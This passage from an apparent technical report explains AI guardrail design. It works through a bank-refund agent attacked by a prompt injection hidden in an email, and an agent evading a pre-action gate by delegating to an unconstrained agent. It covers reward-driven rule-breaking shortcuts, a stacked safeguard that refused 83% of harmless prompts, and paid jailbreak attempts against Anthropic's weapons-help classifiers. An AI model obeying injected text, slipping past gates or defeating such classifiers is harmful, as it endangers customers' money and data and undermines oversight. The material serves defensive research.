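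Zhao and colleagues found that the streaming version's average F1 score was only about two points lower than the generative version's. *PGuard* reports a somewhat larger gap for answers, with 83.0% for the streaming version and 86.6% for the generative one. For prompts, which both versions can read in full, the streaming version did slightly better.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) criticises the streaming version for relying too heavily on the meaning of individual tokens. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that token-level guards give unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms, but their results only partly support this. On all five of their test sets, the streaming version wrongly flagged fewer harmless answers than the generative version did when judging partial text. On the set they built themselves, the streaming version wrongly flagged 13% of harmless answers and the generative version 45%.

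The streaming version also reacted more slowly, catching fewer unsafe answers within the first two sentences on every set. An operator could use it while the answer streams, then run the generative version once on the finished answer. That check could not retract text already shown, but it could trigger a correction or send the conversation to a reviewer.

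## Placement inside an agent

The bank's chatbot could only talk, so a check on its draft answer covered everything it could do. A service agent at the same bank might also read customers' emails, look up accounts and pay refunds. A guardrail on the first prompt would check only the bank's standing instruction to handle complaints. A guardrail on the last answer would check only "We have refunded your fee", which is polite and may even be true. Neither guardrail would catch the agent sending €3,500 to a stranger between those two points.

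An agent reads much of its input after the first check, including emails, search results and tool output, and any of it may contain a prompt injection. Much of the harm an agent can do also happens before the last check. A payment, for example, takes effect when the tool runs. As Besanson argued in *SARC* (2026), a filter on a model's output cannot enforce a rule that the agent breaks by acting on the outside world.

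Harm can also build up over several steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step looks like routine office work, but together they expose confidential data. A guardrail that checks the third step needs information about the first two.

### What a guardrail can inspect

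The final CSIRO taxonomy covers prompts, intermediate results and final results, as well as the parts an agent works with:

- Goals are what the agent is trying to achieve. A guardrail can check that they match the user's intentions and fall within the agent's remit.
- Context may include screen recordings or gestures as well as text.
- Memory holds material from earlier tasks. A false entry planted there can mislead the agent weeks later.
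- Plans list the intended steps. A separate planning tool can check them before the agent starts.
- Workflows are the plans in execution. A guardrail here deals with errors, for example by making a step fail on purpose or retrying a tool call.
- Tools need limits on who may use them and what they may do.
- Knowledge bases supply documents, and a guardrail can keep personal or irrelevant records out of the results.
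- Other agents may receive part of the work. A guardrail can check their record of safe operation first.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues pair each target with suitable actions. The table below groups these actions by effect. It again leaves out the actions "validate" and "evaluate", and it omits prompts, final results and the foundation model as targets.

| Target | Stop | Change | Delay or ask | Recover | Record |
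|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results | – | – | Human intervention | – | Flag |
| Goals | Block | Modify | Defer, human intervention | – | Flag |
| Context | Block | Filter, modify | – | – | Flag |
| Memory | Block, isolate | Filter, modify | Human intervention | Retry | Flag |
| Reasoning | – | Modify | Human intervention | – | Flag |
| Plans | Block | Modify | Defer, human intervention | Retry, fall back | Flag |
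| Workflows | – | – | Defer, human intervention | Retry, fall back, parallel calls | – |
| Tools | Block | – | Defer, human intervention | Retry, fall back, parallel calls | – |
| Knowledge bases | Block, isolate | Filter, modify | – | Retry, redundancy | Flag |
| Other agents | Block, isolate | – | Defer, human intervention | Retry, fall back, parallel calls | Flag |

Shamsujjoha and colleagues say the pairings are illustrative and not exhaustive. They drew the pairings partly from the studies they reviewed and partly from their own inferences.

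This caveat matters because the table omits some useful actions. The table has no "modify" for tools, although a guardrail could remove a confidential attachment from an outgoing email. The original table lists "validate" for goals, reasoning, plans and workflows but not for tools, although checking the amount and recipient is the obvious way to guard a payment. An architect can use the list of targets as a checklist, but should choose the actions afresh for each system.

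### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer emails her bank to say it charged her a €35 card fee twice, and asks for one of the charges back. Someone else has added hidden text to the email, telling the agent to pay the refund into a different account. The table shows how the agent handles the case step by step.

| What the agent does | Target | Check | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
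| Opens the email | Context | A classifier looks for prompt injections | Uncertain | Flag the email and treat its text as untrusted |
| Decides to refund the duplicate fee | Goal | A rule compares the goal with the tasks the bank allows | Safe | Continue |
| Searches the bank's records | Knowledge base | A rule compares each record's owner with the verified sender | Unsafe, because one record belongs to a customer with the same name | Filter out that record |
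| Recalls notes from earlier cases | Memory | A rule checks the source of each note | Unsafe, because a note about a "new account" came from an unverified email | Isolate the note |
| Plans to pay the account named in the hidden text | Plan | A language-model judge compares the plan with the goal and the records | Unsafe | Return the plan for revision |
| Calls the payment tool with €35 and the customer's own account | Tool | Fixed rules compare the amount and account with the original charge | Safe | Run the call |
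| Receives no answer from the payment system | Workflow | A query looks for the payment in the bank's ledger | Uncertain | Defer until the ledger is up to date |
| Writes to the customer, once the ledger shows the payment | Final result | A check looks for account numbers and compares the reply with the ledger | Safe | Send the reply |

The classifier's result for the email was inconclusive, but the judge detected the attack in the plan. If the judge had missed it, the payment rules would have stopped the call because the money was going to an account that had never paid the fee. Those rules do not have to recognise a prompt injection, so they would work equally well if the agent had misread an account number.

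If the bank could run only one of these checks, a check on the payment call would protect its money best, but it would come too late to protect the other customer with the same name, whose record the agent would already have read.

At the seventh step, a guardrail could itself do damage. The taxonomy lists "retry" for both tools and workflows, but retrying a refund that went through without a confirmation would refund the customer twice.

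### SARC: a gate before each tool call

In May 2026, Besanson, of Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, proposed SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints), an architecture for agents in regulated work. Each constraint specifies its source, its class, the condition that software tests, where the test runs and the response. An agent must never break a hard constraint. It may break a soft constraint for a stated penalty, and an escalation constraint passes the decision to a person.

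Software enforces the constraints at four points:

- The Pre-Action Gate tests a tool call before it runs. Hard constraints belong here whenever the proposed action contains the facts needed to test them.
- The Action-Time Monitor watches the call while it runs and can interrupt it, for example when its cost passes a limit.
- The Post-Action Auditor compares the situation before and after the call. It cannot undo the action but can prevent the next one.
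- The Escalation Router sends a flagged action to the right person and returns the decision to the agent.

The gate, the monitor and the auditor run locally at every step. If ℓ stands for the time that each part takes, one step lasts

ℓ_step = ℓ_model + ℓ_gate + ℓ_tool + ℓ_monitor + ℓ_auditor.

The sum excludes the router because the cases it escalates wait in a queue for a human. Each escalation therefore needs a deadline. In Besanson's example, an order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system fails closed by denying the order if nobody answers. If the manager changes the order, it goes back through the gate.

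In the refund case, the gate would compare the account and amount with those of the original charge. The monitor could cancel a call that took too long, and the auditor could confirm that exactly €35 had left the bank. A refund above the agent's limit would go to the router.

Besanson points out that an agent could get around the gate by passing a forbidden task to another agent that has no such constraint. In SARC, the second agent therefore inherits the first one's constraints, so on the delegated task it may do only what both agents are allowed to do. For example, if the service agent may refund up to €100 and a payments agent may transfer up to €10,000, the payments agent may refund at most €100 on the service agent's behalf.

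Besanson also explains why penalties in an agent's reward cannot replace a gate. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward G if it goes well, but has a probability ε of breaking a rule, which costs a penalty M. Its expected reward is

(1 − ε)G − εM.

With G = 100, M = 10,000 and ε = 0.5%, this comes to 99.5 − 50 = 49.5. An agent that maximises reward will take the shortcut if the alternative earns nothing. A larger penalty would deter it in this case, but with any finite penalty the agent will still take the shortcut if the risk is small enough.

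The most contestable part of SARC is its rule against using language models to check an action before it runs. Besanson argues that a check should take about as long as a tool call or less, and always less time than a call to the agent's own model. Asking a second language model whether an action is acceptable would double the delay at each step and make the check as unpredictable as the behaviour it is supposed to limit. If a check has to interpret language, Besanson recommends training a fixed classifier or writing a rule in advance.

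The argument about delay depends on the size of the judge. Besanson assumes that a strong model takes tens of seconds per step. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about each action, took 5 to 7 seconds. Llama Guard 4, a smaller judge that mainly classifies text, took less than half a second. The argument about unpredictability is stronger but easy to overstate. A fixed classifier is easier to test and audit because it gives the same text the same score every time, but that score can still be wrong.

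Besanson tested the design in a simulation of a purchasing agent that placed 1,000 orders per run. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, and new suppliers needed a review. With only an audit afterwards, an average of 26.8 large orders per run went through without approval. A filter on the model's output reduced this to 19.4. Neither SARC nor a few simple rules in the agent's code let any through. Unlike SARC, however, the simple rules included no supplier review and let 129 new suppliers through.

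The zero follows from the set-up, because the simulated conditions were exact and the gate never failed. Besanson therefore also ran versions with faults. When the conditions missed 10% of violations and the enforcement failed 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders per run went through without approval. Simple multiplication gives almost the same answer:

26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.9.

In the simulation, SARC escalated about 160 of every 1,000 orders, which would take staff 16 hours to review at the assumed six minutes each. Besanson has not yet tested SARC against prompt injections, and a gate that checked only amounts would have let the €35 go to the wrong account.

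### DreamGuard: predicting later risk

SARC needs someone to write a condition for every harm. DreamGuard, from researchers at Zhejiang University and two other Chinese universities, instead learns from recordings of safe and unsafe runs. Before each action it returns "pass", "hold" or "block", in five steps:

1. A language model with 4 billion parameters, which stays unchanged, converts the task, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
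2. A small recurrent network updates its summary of the run so far. The summary has a fixed size, so a check at step 50 costs no more than one at step 2.
3. The network predicts how the summary would look after the proposed action.
4. One predictor estimates whether this action would cause harm immediately. Another estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.
5. The system combines the scores and compares them with two thresholds.

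To train the second predictor, Lin and colleagues had to decide how risky the harmless steps before a harmful one should count. For a step that comes h steps before the first harmful one, they set the target score at

y = exp(−(h − 1) / 1.5) for h = 1, 2 or 3,

and at zero for earlier steps. The last step before the harm gets 1, the one before it about 0.51 and the one before that about 0.26. In the file example, moving the file into the workspace folder would score high if the next step was to publish the link.

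Early signs are often weak, so the system keeps two averages of the second predictor's scores. One covers the last few steps, and the other gives gradually less weight to older steps. It combines them with the immediate score. Leaving out the weights that the team tuned, the formula is

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

Scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 give S = 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.73. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore hold the action, even though the highest single score is 0.5. S is not a true probability, because two of its three inputs come from the same predictor.

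The team took the highest score from each harmless run and set the thresholds so that only a chosen share of those scores exceeded them. Limiting false alarms per run accounts for how they add up when a guardrail checks every step.

Lin and colleagues trained the system and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a collection in which risk builds up gradually. They then used the system unchanged on three other collections, which mostly contain immediate dangers.

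| Test | Unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

The SafetyDrift result is impressive but is probably based on very few cases. Every percentage of flagged runs reported for this test, for DreamGuard and its six competitors, is a multiple of 1/27. This suggests that the test set has about 27 unsafe and 27 harmless runs, in which case one more mistake would change a result by almost four percentage points.

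On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injections in everyday office tasks, DreamGuard flagged nearly 30% of harmless runs. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.3% of them and still caught 67.4% of the unsafe runs. Based on these figures, a bank whose customers are mostly honest might well prefer Llama Guard 4. An operator using DreamGuard should at least reset its thresholds using runs from the operator's own agent, as Lin and colleagues also suggest.

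The share of unsafe runs flagged includes runs in which the first warning came after the harm, so the team also measured how often DreamGuard stepped in before the first harmful action. It did so in 96.3% of unsafe runs in SafetyDrift, by an average of 3.6 steps, but in only 34.8% of unsafe runs in ASSE-Security. Stopping early also risks interrupting legitimate work, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. DreamGuard cannot suggest a safer action, whereas TRIAD gives the agent feedback it can use to revise its plan.

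In a live test with simulated tools, an agent based on GPT-5.1 worked through 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. Without a guardrail, it reached a safe outcome in 9 unsafe cases and completed 49 harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, it reached a safe outcome in 35 unsafe cases and completed 47 harmless tasks. With TS-Guard, the best competitor, it reached 32 safe outcomes and also completed 47 harmless tasks.

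Memory of earlier steps seems to matter a good deal. Without the recurrent network, the system scored each step from the current information alone and flagged every unsafe run in ASSE-Security, but also 73.7% of the harmless ones.

DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds on average, so a learned check can be fast enough to meet Besanson's rule on delay. But its verdicts, like those based on other combined scores, are harder to explain than those of a fixed rule.

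### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

A guardrail that looks for prompt injections will miss some. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) therefore proposes limiting what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text, so that the text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both they and their defences depend on current language models. The proposed patterns make an agent less flexible in order to make attacks harder or impossible.

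One way to apply the principle is to fix the agent's steps before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by having a model write the plan as a small program based on the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only the values that the program needs. In the bank, this could work as follows:

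1. An employee asks the agent to refund the duplicate fee that a customer has complained about.
2. The planning model, which has not seen the email, writes a program. The program gets the date of the fee from the email, finds the two charges in the ledger, refunds one to the account that paid it and sends a confirmation.
3. The reading model extracts the date from the email.
4. The software that runs the program records that the date came from the email, while the amount and the account came from the ledger.
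5. Before the payment, the software checks these origins against the bank's policy, which accepts an amount and an account only from the ledger.

The hidden text could make the reading model return the wrong date, so the program might find no duplicate fee or refund a different one. But even if the attack went undetected, the text could not add a payment to the program or control where the money goes.

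*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares these checks with sandboxing, which restricts an agent to certain programs and connections. If a sandbox allows outgoing email, a prompt injection can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can stop this because it checks where the data in each tool call came from. It is also less restrictive than the rule in Schneider's work, which forbids an agent from sending anything after it reads a file. Under CaMeL, an agent could read a confidential contract and still email a hotel, as long as the message contained nothing from the contract.

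With this restriction, the agent can no longer do every task. It can still do tasks whose steps follow from a trusted request, such as refunding a duplicate fee or summarising a document, but not those in which the untrusted text has to determine the steps. For example, "Do whatever this customer asks" is a natural instruction for a service agent, but no one can write the program for it without reading the customer's email.

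The bank could get some of these tasks back by preparing programs for common complaints and letting the reading model choose one. The email would then influence which program runs, so each program would have to be safe even if the model chose it by mistake. Other complaints would go to an employee.

The policy can also block a legitimate request. A customer who has closed her old account may want the refund sent to a new one, but the software would refuse because the new account number comes from her email. The bank would need another trusted source for the number, such as a form in its secure app.

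The language CaMeL's program is written in limits how far the program can be trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that CaMeL's restricted version of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse before they run, such as Python's error handling. If a program stops when a private value is too large, the fact that it stopped reveals something about that value. The paper mentions FlowCaml, a language that enforces limits on information flow before a program starts, as an earlier approach to the problem.

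Even so, CaMeL needs neither retraining nor access to the model's internals. This kind of separation looks like the strongest of the three designs for agents that have a narrow range of tasks and can move money. SARC and CaMeL also work well together, because a gate can use a value's origin as one of its conditions.

### Harms that no crisp rule describes

All of SARC's conditions, and CaMeL's checks on origins, depend on facts that software can look up. Some harms can't be identified from such facts. Suppose a customer writes to the service agent several times about losing her job, and each reply kindly mentions one of the bank's loans. No reply contains a forbidden word, and the agent calls no tool. A human reading the whole exchange might still say the bank was pressuring someone in distress.

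Besanson accepts part of this objection. If the conditions miss a kind of harm, SARC will faithfully enforce the wrong rules, and its records will show no violations. But the ban on language-model checks makes such harms harder to cover, because a language-model judge that reads the conversation may be the only practical way to detect them.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (May 2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, address this problem without discussing SARC. They work on robots that talk to people in homes and schools, where rules such as "be empathetic" or "do not escalate conflict" are important but hard to turn into tests. They argue that many failures build up over a conversation. They propose constraining the whole interaction, as engineers constrain robots that must never enter a dangerous position.

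In their notation, s is the state of the interaction, including everything said so far, and a is the system's next action. The next state is f(s, a, ξ), where ξ stands for whatever the system cannot control, such as the user's reaction. If S_safe is the set of acceptable states, the system may take only the actions in

A_safe(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) is in S_safe for every possible ξ}.

A system that starts in an acceptable state will stay in acceptable states if it always chooses replies that can lead only to acceptable states, however the user reacts. This requirement is stricter than judging each reply by itself, because a polite reply may still lead to a state that the system should avoid. In practice, nobody can list every possible reaction or knows the function that determines how a human conversation moves from one state to the next.

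The team's Grounded Observer approximates the idea. One model drafts a reply, and a separate observer scores it against a set of rules before the user hears it. For example, a rule may require an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user seems frustrated. Each rule has a tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.05, a reply that scores 0.47 passes, perhaps with advice for the next turn, but one that scores 0.21 goes back for rewriting. If the reply still fails after a limited number of attempts, the system uses a prepared one.

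Like SARC, this design compares a number with a threshold, but the number is an estimate, such as an empathy score of 0.47, rather than a fact, such as a €35 payment. The observer can therefore cover harms that SARC cannot, but if its estimate of the user's mood is wrong, the rule may fail without anyone noticing. A bank could reasonably use such scores to rewrite a tactless reply, but should not rely on them alone to decide an irreversible payment.

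Ramnauth and colleagues describe three uses of the observer, the first of which was small talk. Language models prompted at the start to chat casually kept drifting back to giving information and offering help. The observer checked features such as length, tone and topic throughout the conversation. Each rule tolerated small deviations, but together the rules kept the conversation to small talk.

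The second was a robot that helped adults with autism practise conversation at home. Its most important safety measure was often to skip a session, which it did when a camera detected several people and a microphone picked up what seemed to be a conversation. A guardrail that checked only the robot's words could not have prevented the interruption.

In the third, a robot spent a month helping upset children at a public school calm down. Each activity, such as a breathing exercise, had its own observer, and a higher-level observer decided when to start, stop or change activities. The robot sometimes had to break rules of politeness, for instance by interrupting a child who was stuck on one subject.

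These cases show that the approach can work outside a laboratory, but Ramnauth and colleagues do not claim they prove it beats other guardrails. The researchers also have not yet built the version closest to the formal definition, in which the observer would simulate the next few turns before approving a reply.

The school robot case also partly supports Besanson's concern about slow checks. A suitable reply that arrives late can seem dismissive to an upset child and make matters worse, so an observer that keeps sending replies back for rewriting can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

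## Combining guardrails in layers and cascades

In the refund case, the hidden instruction had to get past a classifier, a judge and the payment rules. Each of these guardrails is a layer, and any layer can stop the action on its own. In a cascade, a cheap check runs on every case and sends only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check. This saves money, but the expensive check never runs on cases that the cheap one clears.

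### The Swiss cheese model and the CSIRO architecture

The usual picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared defences against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce the risk substantially, although none is completely effective.

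*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that Reason also separated the active failure that directly causes an accident from the latent failures behind it. At the bank, the active failure might be an agent's payment to a stranger. A latent failure might be a list of approved accounts that nobody had updated for a year. If several layers consult that list, this one neglected task makes a hole in all of them. The same paper describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft as it broke up. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up disabled two more, leaving only one.

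Shamsujjoha and colleagues based their reference architecture, a template that designers can adapt, on Reason's model. The architecture puts guardrails around an agent whose four components gather context, reason and plan, carry out the plan, and store memories. A layer can protect a quality attribute, a stage of the pipeline, a part of the agent or some combination, such as privacy in prompts or security in tools. The paper lists seven attributes, three stages and ten parts, which gives 7 × (3 + 10) = 91 ways to pair an attribute with a stage or part. No team would build all of them, and the architecture does not prioritize them.

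A logging infrastructure called AgentOps records what happens at each stage, what the agent's parts do and which guardrails act, along with details such as the model version and the time. Guardrails can also use these records. For example, after three suspicious payments in a day, the system could require human approval for the next one.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues did not validate the architecture in operation, but planned to implement it later in a platform for scientific agents. The design relies on their claim that different layers have different gaps, so one layer often catches what another misses. They do not measure whether this is true. An operator could do so with the logs, but only if every layer checks at least a sample of the same cases. If the system stops at the first layer that blocks, the logs won't include what the later layers would have done.

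### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, a miss by one layer says nothing about whether the others will miss the same case. The share that gets past all three is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If all three layers miss the same 10% of cases, the stack also misses 10%, and the second and third layers add only cost and false alarms. That miss rate is 100 times what it would be if the layers' misses were independent.

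*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if five safety techniques each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, the probability that all five fail together is one in ten billion. Few engineers would believe that figure without evidence that the failures are independent.

False alarms add up instead, because any layer can stop a harmless case. If three layers each flag 1% of harmless cases independently, together they flag

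1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

Independence between layers raises the combined false-alarm rate. If all three layers flagged the same harmless cases, the combined rate would stay at 1%. Ideally, the layers would miss different harmful cases but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones.

The operator could bring the total back to 1% by making each layer flag only about 0.33% of harmless cases, but each layer would then miss more harm. The operator could instead act only when at least two of the three layers flag a case. If the layers' errors are independent, this lowers false alarms to about 0.03% but raises misses from 0.1% to 2.8%.

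Most real stacks fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that check the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10%, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which is 1% at ρ = 0, 4.6% at ρ = 0.4 and 10% at ρ = 1. So with even a moderate correlation, the second layer only about halves the misses, whereas it would cut them to a tenth if the layers' misses were independent.

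### A warning from ordinary software

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate programmers write several versions, running them side by side and following the majority. This method relies on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

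Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required each program to pass 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

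Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Three points are on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes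 in the same places.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single task and might not extend to others. They concluded that a system built from separate versions may be less reliable than the multiplication predicts, not that separate versions are useless. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

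Showing that failures are independent is also difficult. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Guardrails have a milder version of this problem. If a stack misses none of n harmful test cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. Testing 500 harmful cases with no misses therefore gives a limit of about 0.6%, and showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses.

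### Which guardrails miss different cases

Guardrails can also fail together simply because some harmful cases are harder to recognise. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and two judges each miss 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and the judges each miss 82%. Each judge then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, together they miss

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%,

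whereas multiplying the overall rates gives 1%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested how much guardrails on agents' actions overlap. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which a guardrail should have blocked 560. The five layers were a set of 174 fixed text patterns from AgentTrust, the checker for agents' use of tools, and four language-model judges. The table shows two pairs of these layers, with an escalation to a human counted as a catch.

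| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed almost exactly as many cases together as the multiplication predicts, while the two judges missed nearly five times as many. Yang expresses the difference as an equivalent number of independent layers:

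n = ln P / ln g

P is the share of cases that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges together count as 1.3 layers, and the rules and the judge together count as about 2.

Choosing judges from different suppliers made them only slightly more independent. Pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek counted as about 1.3 to 1.4 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs from one supplier. Judges may become less independent as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines pipelines where AI models write, defend and test software, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

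A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to its value in the stack. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting escalations as misses), but a stack of any three judges already caught every additional case these rules caught. An operator choosing a new layer should therefore test it on the cases the existing stack misses.

Some conclusions also depended on how escalations were counted. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those escalations count as caught, and 9.8% if they count as missed. The lower figure assumes that a reviewer is available and makes the right decision.

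These results come from prepared examples, without an attacker who adapts to the guardrails, and Yang could not show statistically that the rules and the judges fail independently. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection on unfamiliar subjects, such as cloud identities and databases. Even if two layers fail independently, one that misses half of all cases lets through about half of what the other misses. Fixed rules therefore complement a judge mainly where someone has written rules for the risks in question.

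Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a larger stack around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Its seven layers included an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes and a filter for unlikely text. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, one other layer reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. Against a different kind of attack, the guard model let 19% through.

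The full stack also refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, well above the 60% estimated by combining the layers' separately measured refusals. These prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Still, the researchers had set every layer with an adjustable threshold to block only 1% of a collection of general instructions. The stack may have exceeded the estimate because some layers change the prompt or the way the model answers, so later layers receive different input than when they were tested alone. An operator should therefore measure how often the complete stack refuses harmless prompts in the system's own traffic.

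### The cost of a cascade

In a cascade, let c₁ be the cost of the first check for each case, c₂ the cost of the second and p the share of cases that the first check passes on. For N cases, the first check costs N × c₁ and the second costs p × N × c₂, so the average cost per case is

c₁ + p × c₂.

Running the second check on every case would cost c₂ per case. The cascade is cheaper whenever c₁ / c₂ is below 1 − p. For example, if the first check sends 10% of cases to the second, the cascade saves money as long as the first check costs less than 90% as much as the second.

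Cascades and layers have opposite effects on errors. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Harm gets through if | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, either of which can block | Both miss it | 1% | 2% |
| A cascade that blocks only if both checks flag the case | Either misses it | 19% | 0.01% |

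The second row is a bad design because the first check passes far too few cases to the second. A cascade needs a first check that flags many cases. If the first check misses only 1% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones, the cascade misses 10.9% of harmful cases and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Its miss rate is almost the same as the second check's alone, and it uses about a tenth of the computation if the first check needs very little. In practice, false alarms would fall by less than calculated here, because both checks tend to flag the same harmless cases.

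The operator can accept many false alarms from the first check because they only add computation. A miss at that stage is more serious because even a perfectly accurate second check cannot correct it.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic tested these ideas on a large scale in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each system was designed to address a weakness in an earlier one.

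1. The first was their version of the January 2025 design, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Further testing found attacks that got past it because neither classifier read the answer together with its prompt.
2. The second replaced both with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone and then checks each new part of the answer in the context of the whole conversation. This caught more attacks but needed 50% more computation, because a larger model now read the answers.
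3. The third was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first was about a third of the size and cost of the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The team set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks.
4. The fourth, intended for production, used a probe as its first stage. When the probe's score was high enough, a separate classifier read the exchange too, and the system combined the two scores.

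Anthropic tested the systems by paying people to look for ways around them. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
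|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost formula fits these figures fairly well. If the larger classifier in the third system costs 1 per exchange, the smaller one costs about 1/3 and the cascade costs

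1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.433.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the total, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Making the second stage more efficient would therefore have saved little, so the obvious next step was to replace the first.

The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the fourth system's compute is roughly 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.433, in line with the fall from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table.

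The cascades produced only part of the savings in computation. Moving from the exchange classifier to the two-stage system reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, but the updated second-stage classifier alone would have reduced it by a factor of 3. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of 1.8. The formula gives 1 / 0.433, or about 2.3, and the difference may come from rounded inputs or from computation that the formula leaves out. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction compares the production system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four systems. Compared with the first system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

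The evidence on security is weaker than the falling rates suggest, because the rates are based on so few vulnerabilities. One discovery in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes the measured rates of all four systems. The tests also changed. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and revised the rewards after the second system, and the classifiers protected different Claude models. The later systems are probably better than the first, but the order of the last three is uncertain.

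The severity of the vulnerabilities supports the same conclusion. Against the first system, four attacks obtained answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. Against the exchange classifier, only one attack did so, and it took 100 hours. No participant managed this against the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. No one in the paid programme managed it against the cascade of two classifiers either, but expert testers outside the programme eventually found such attacks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

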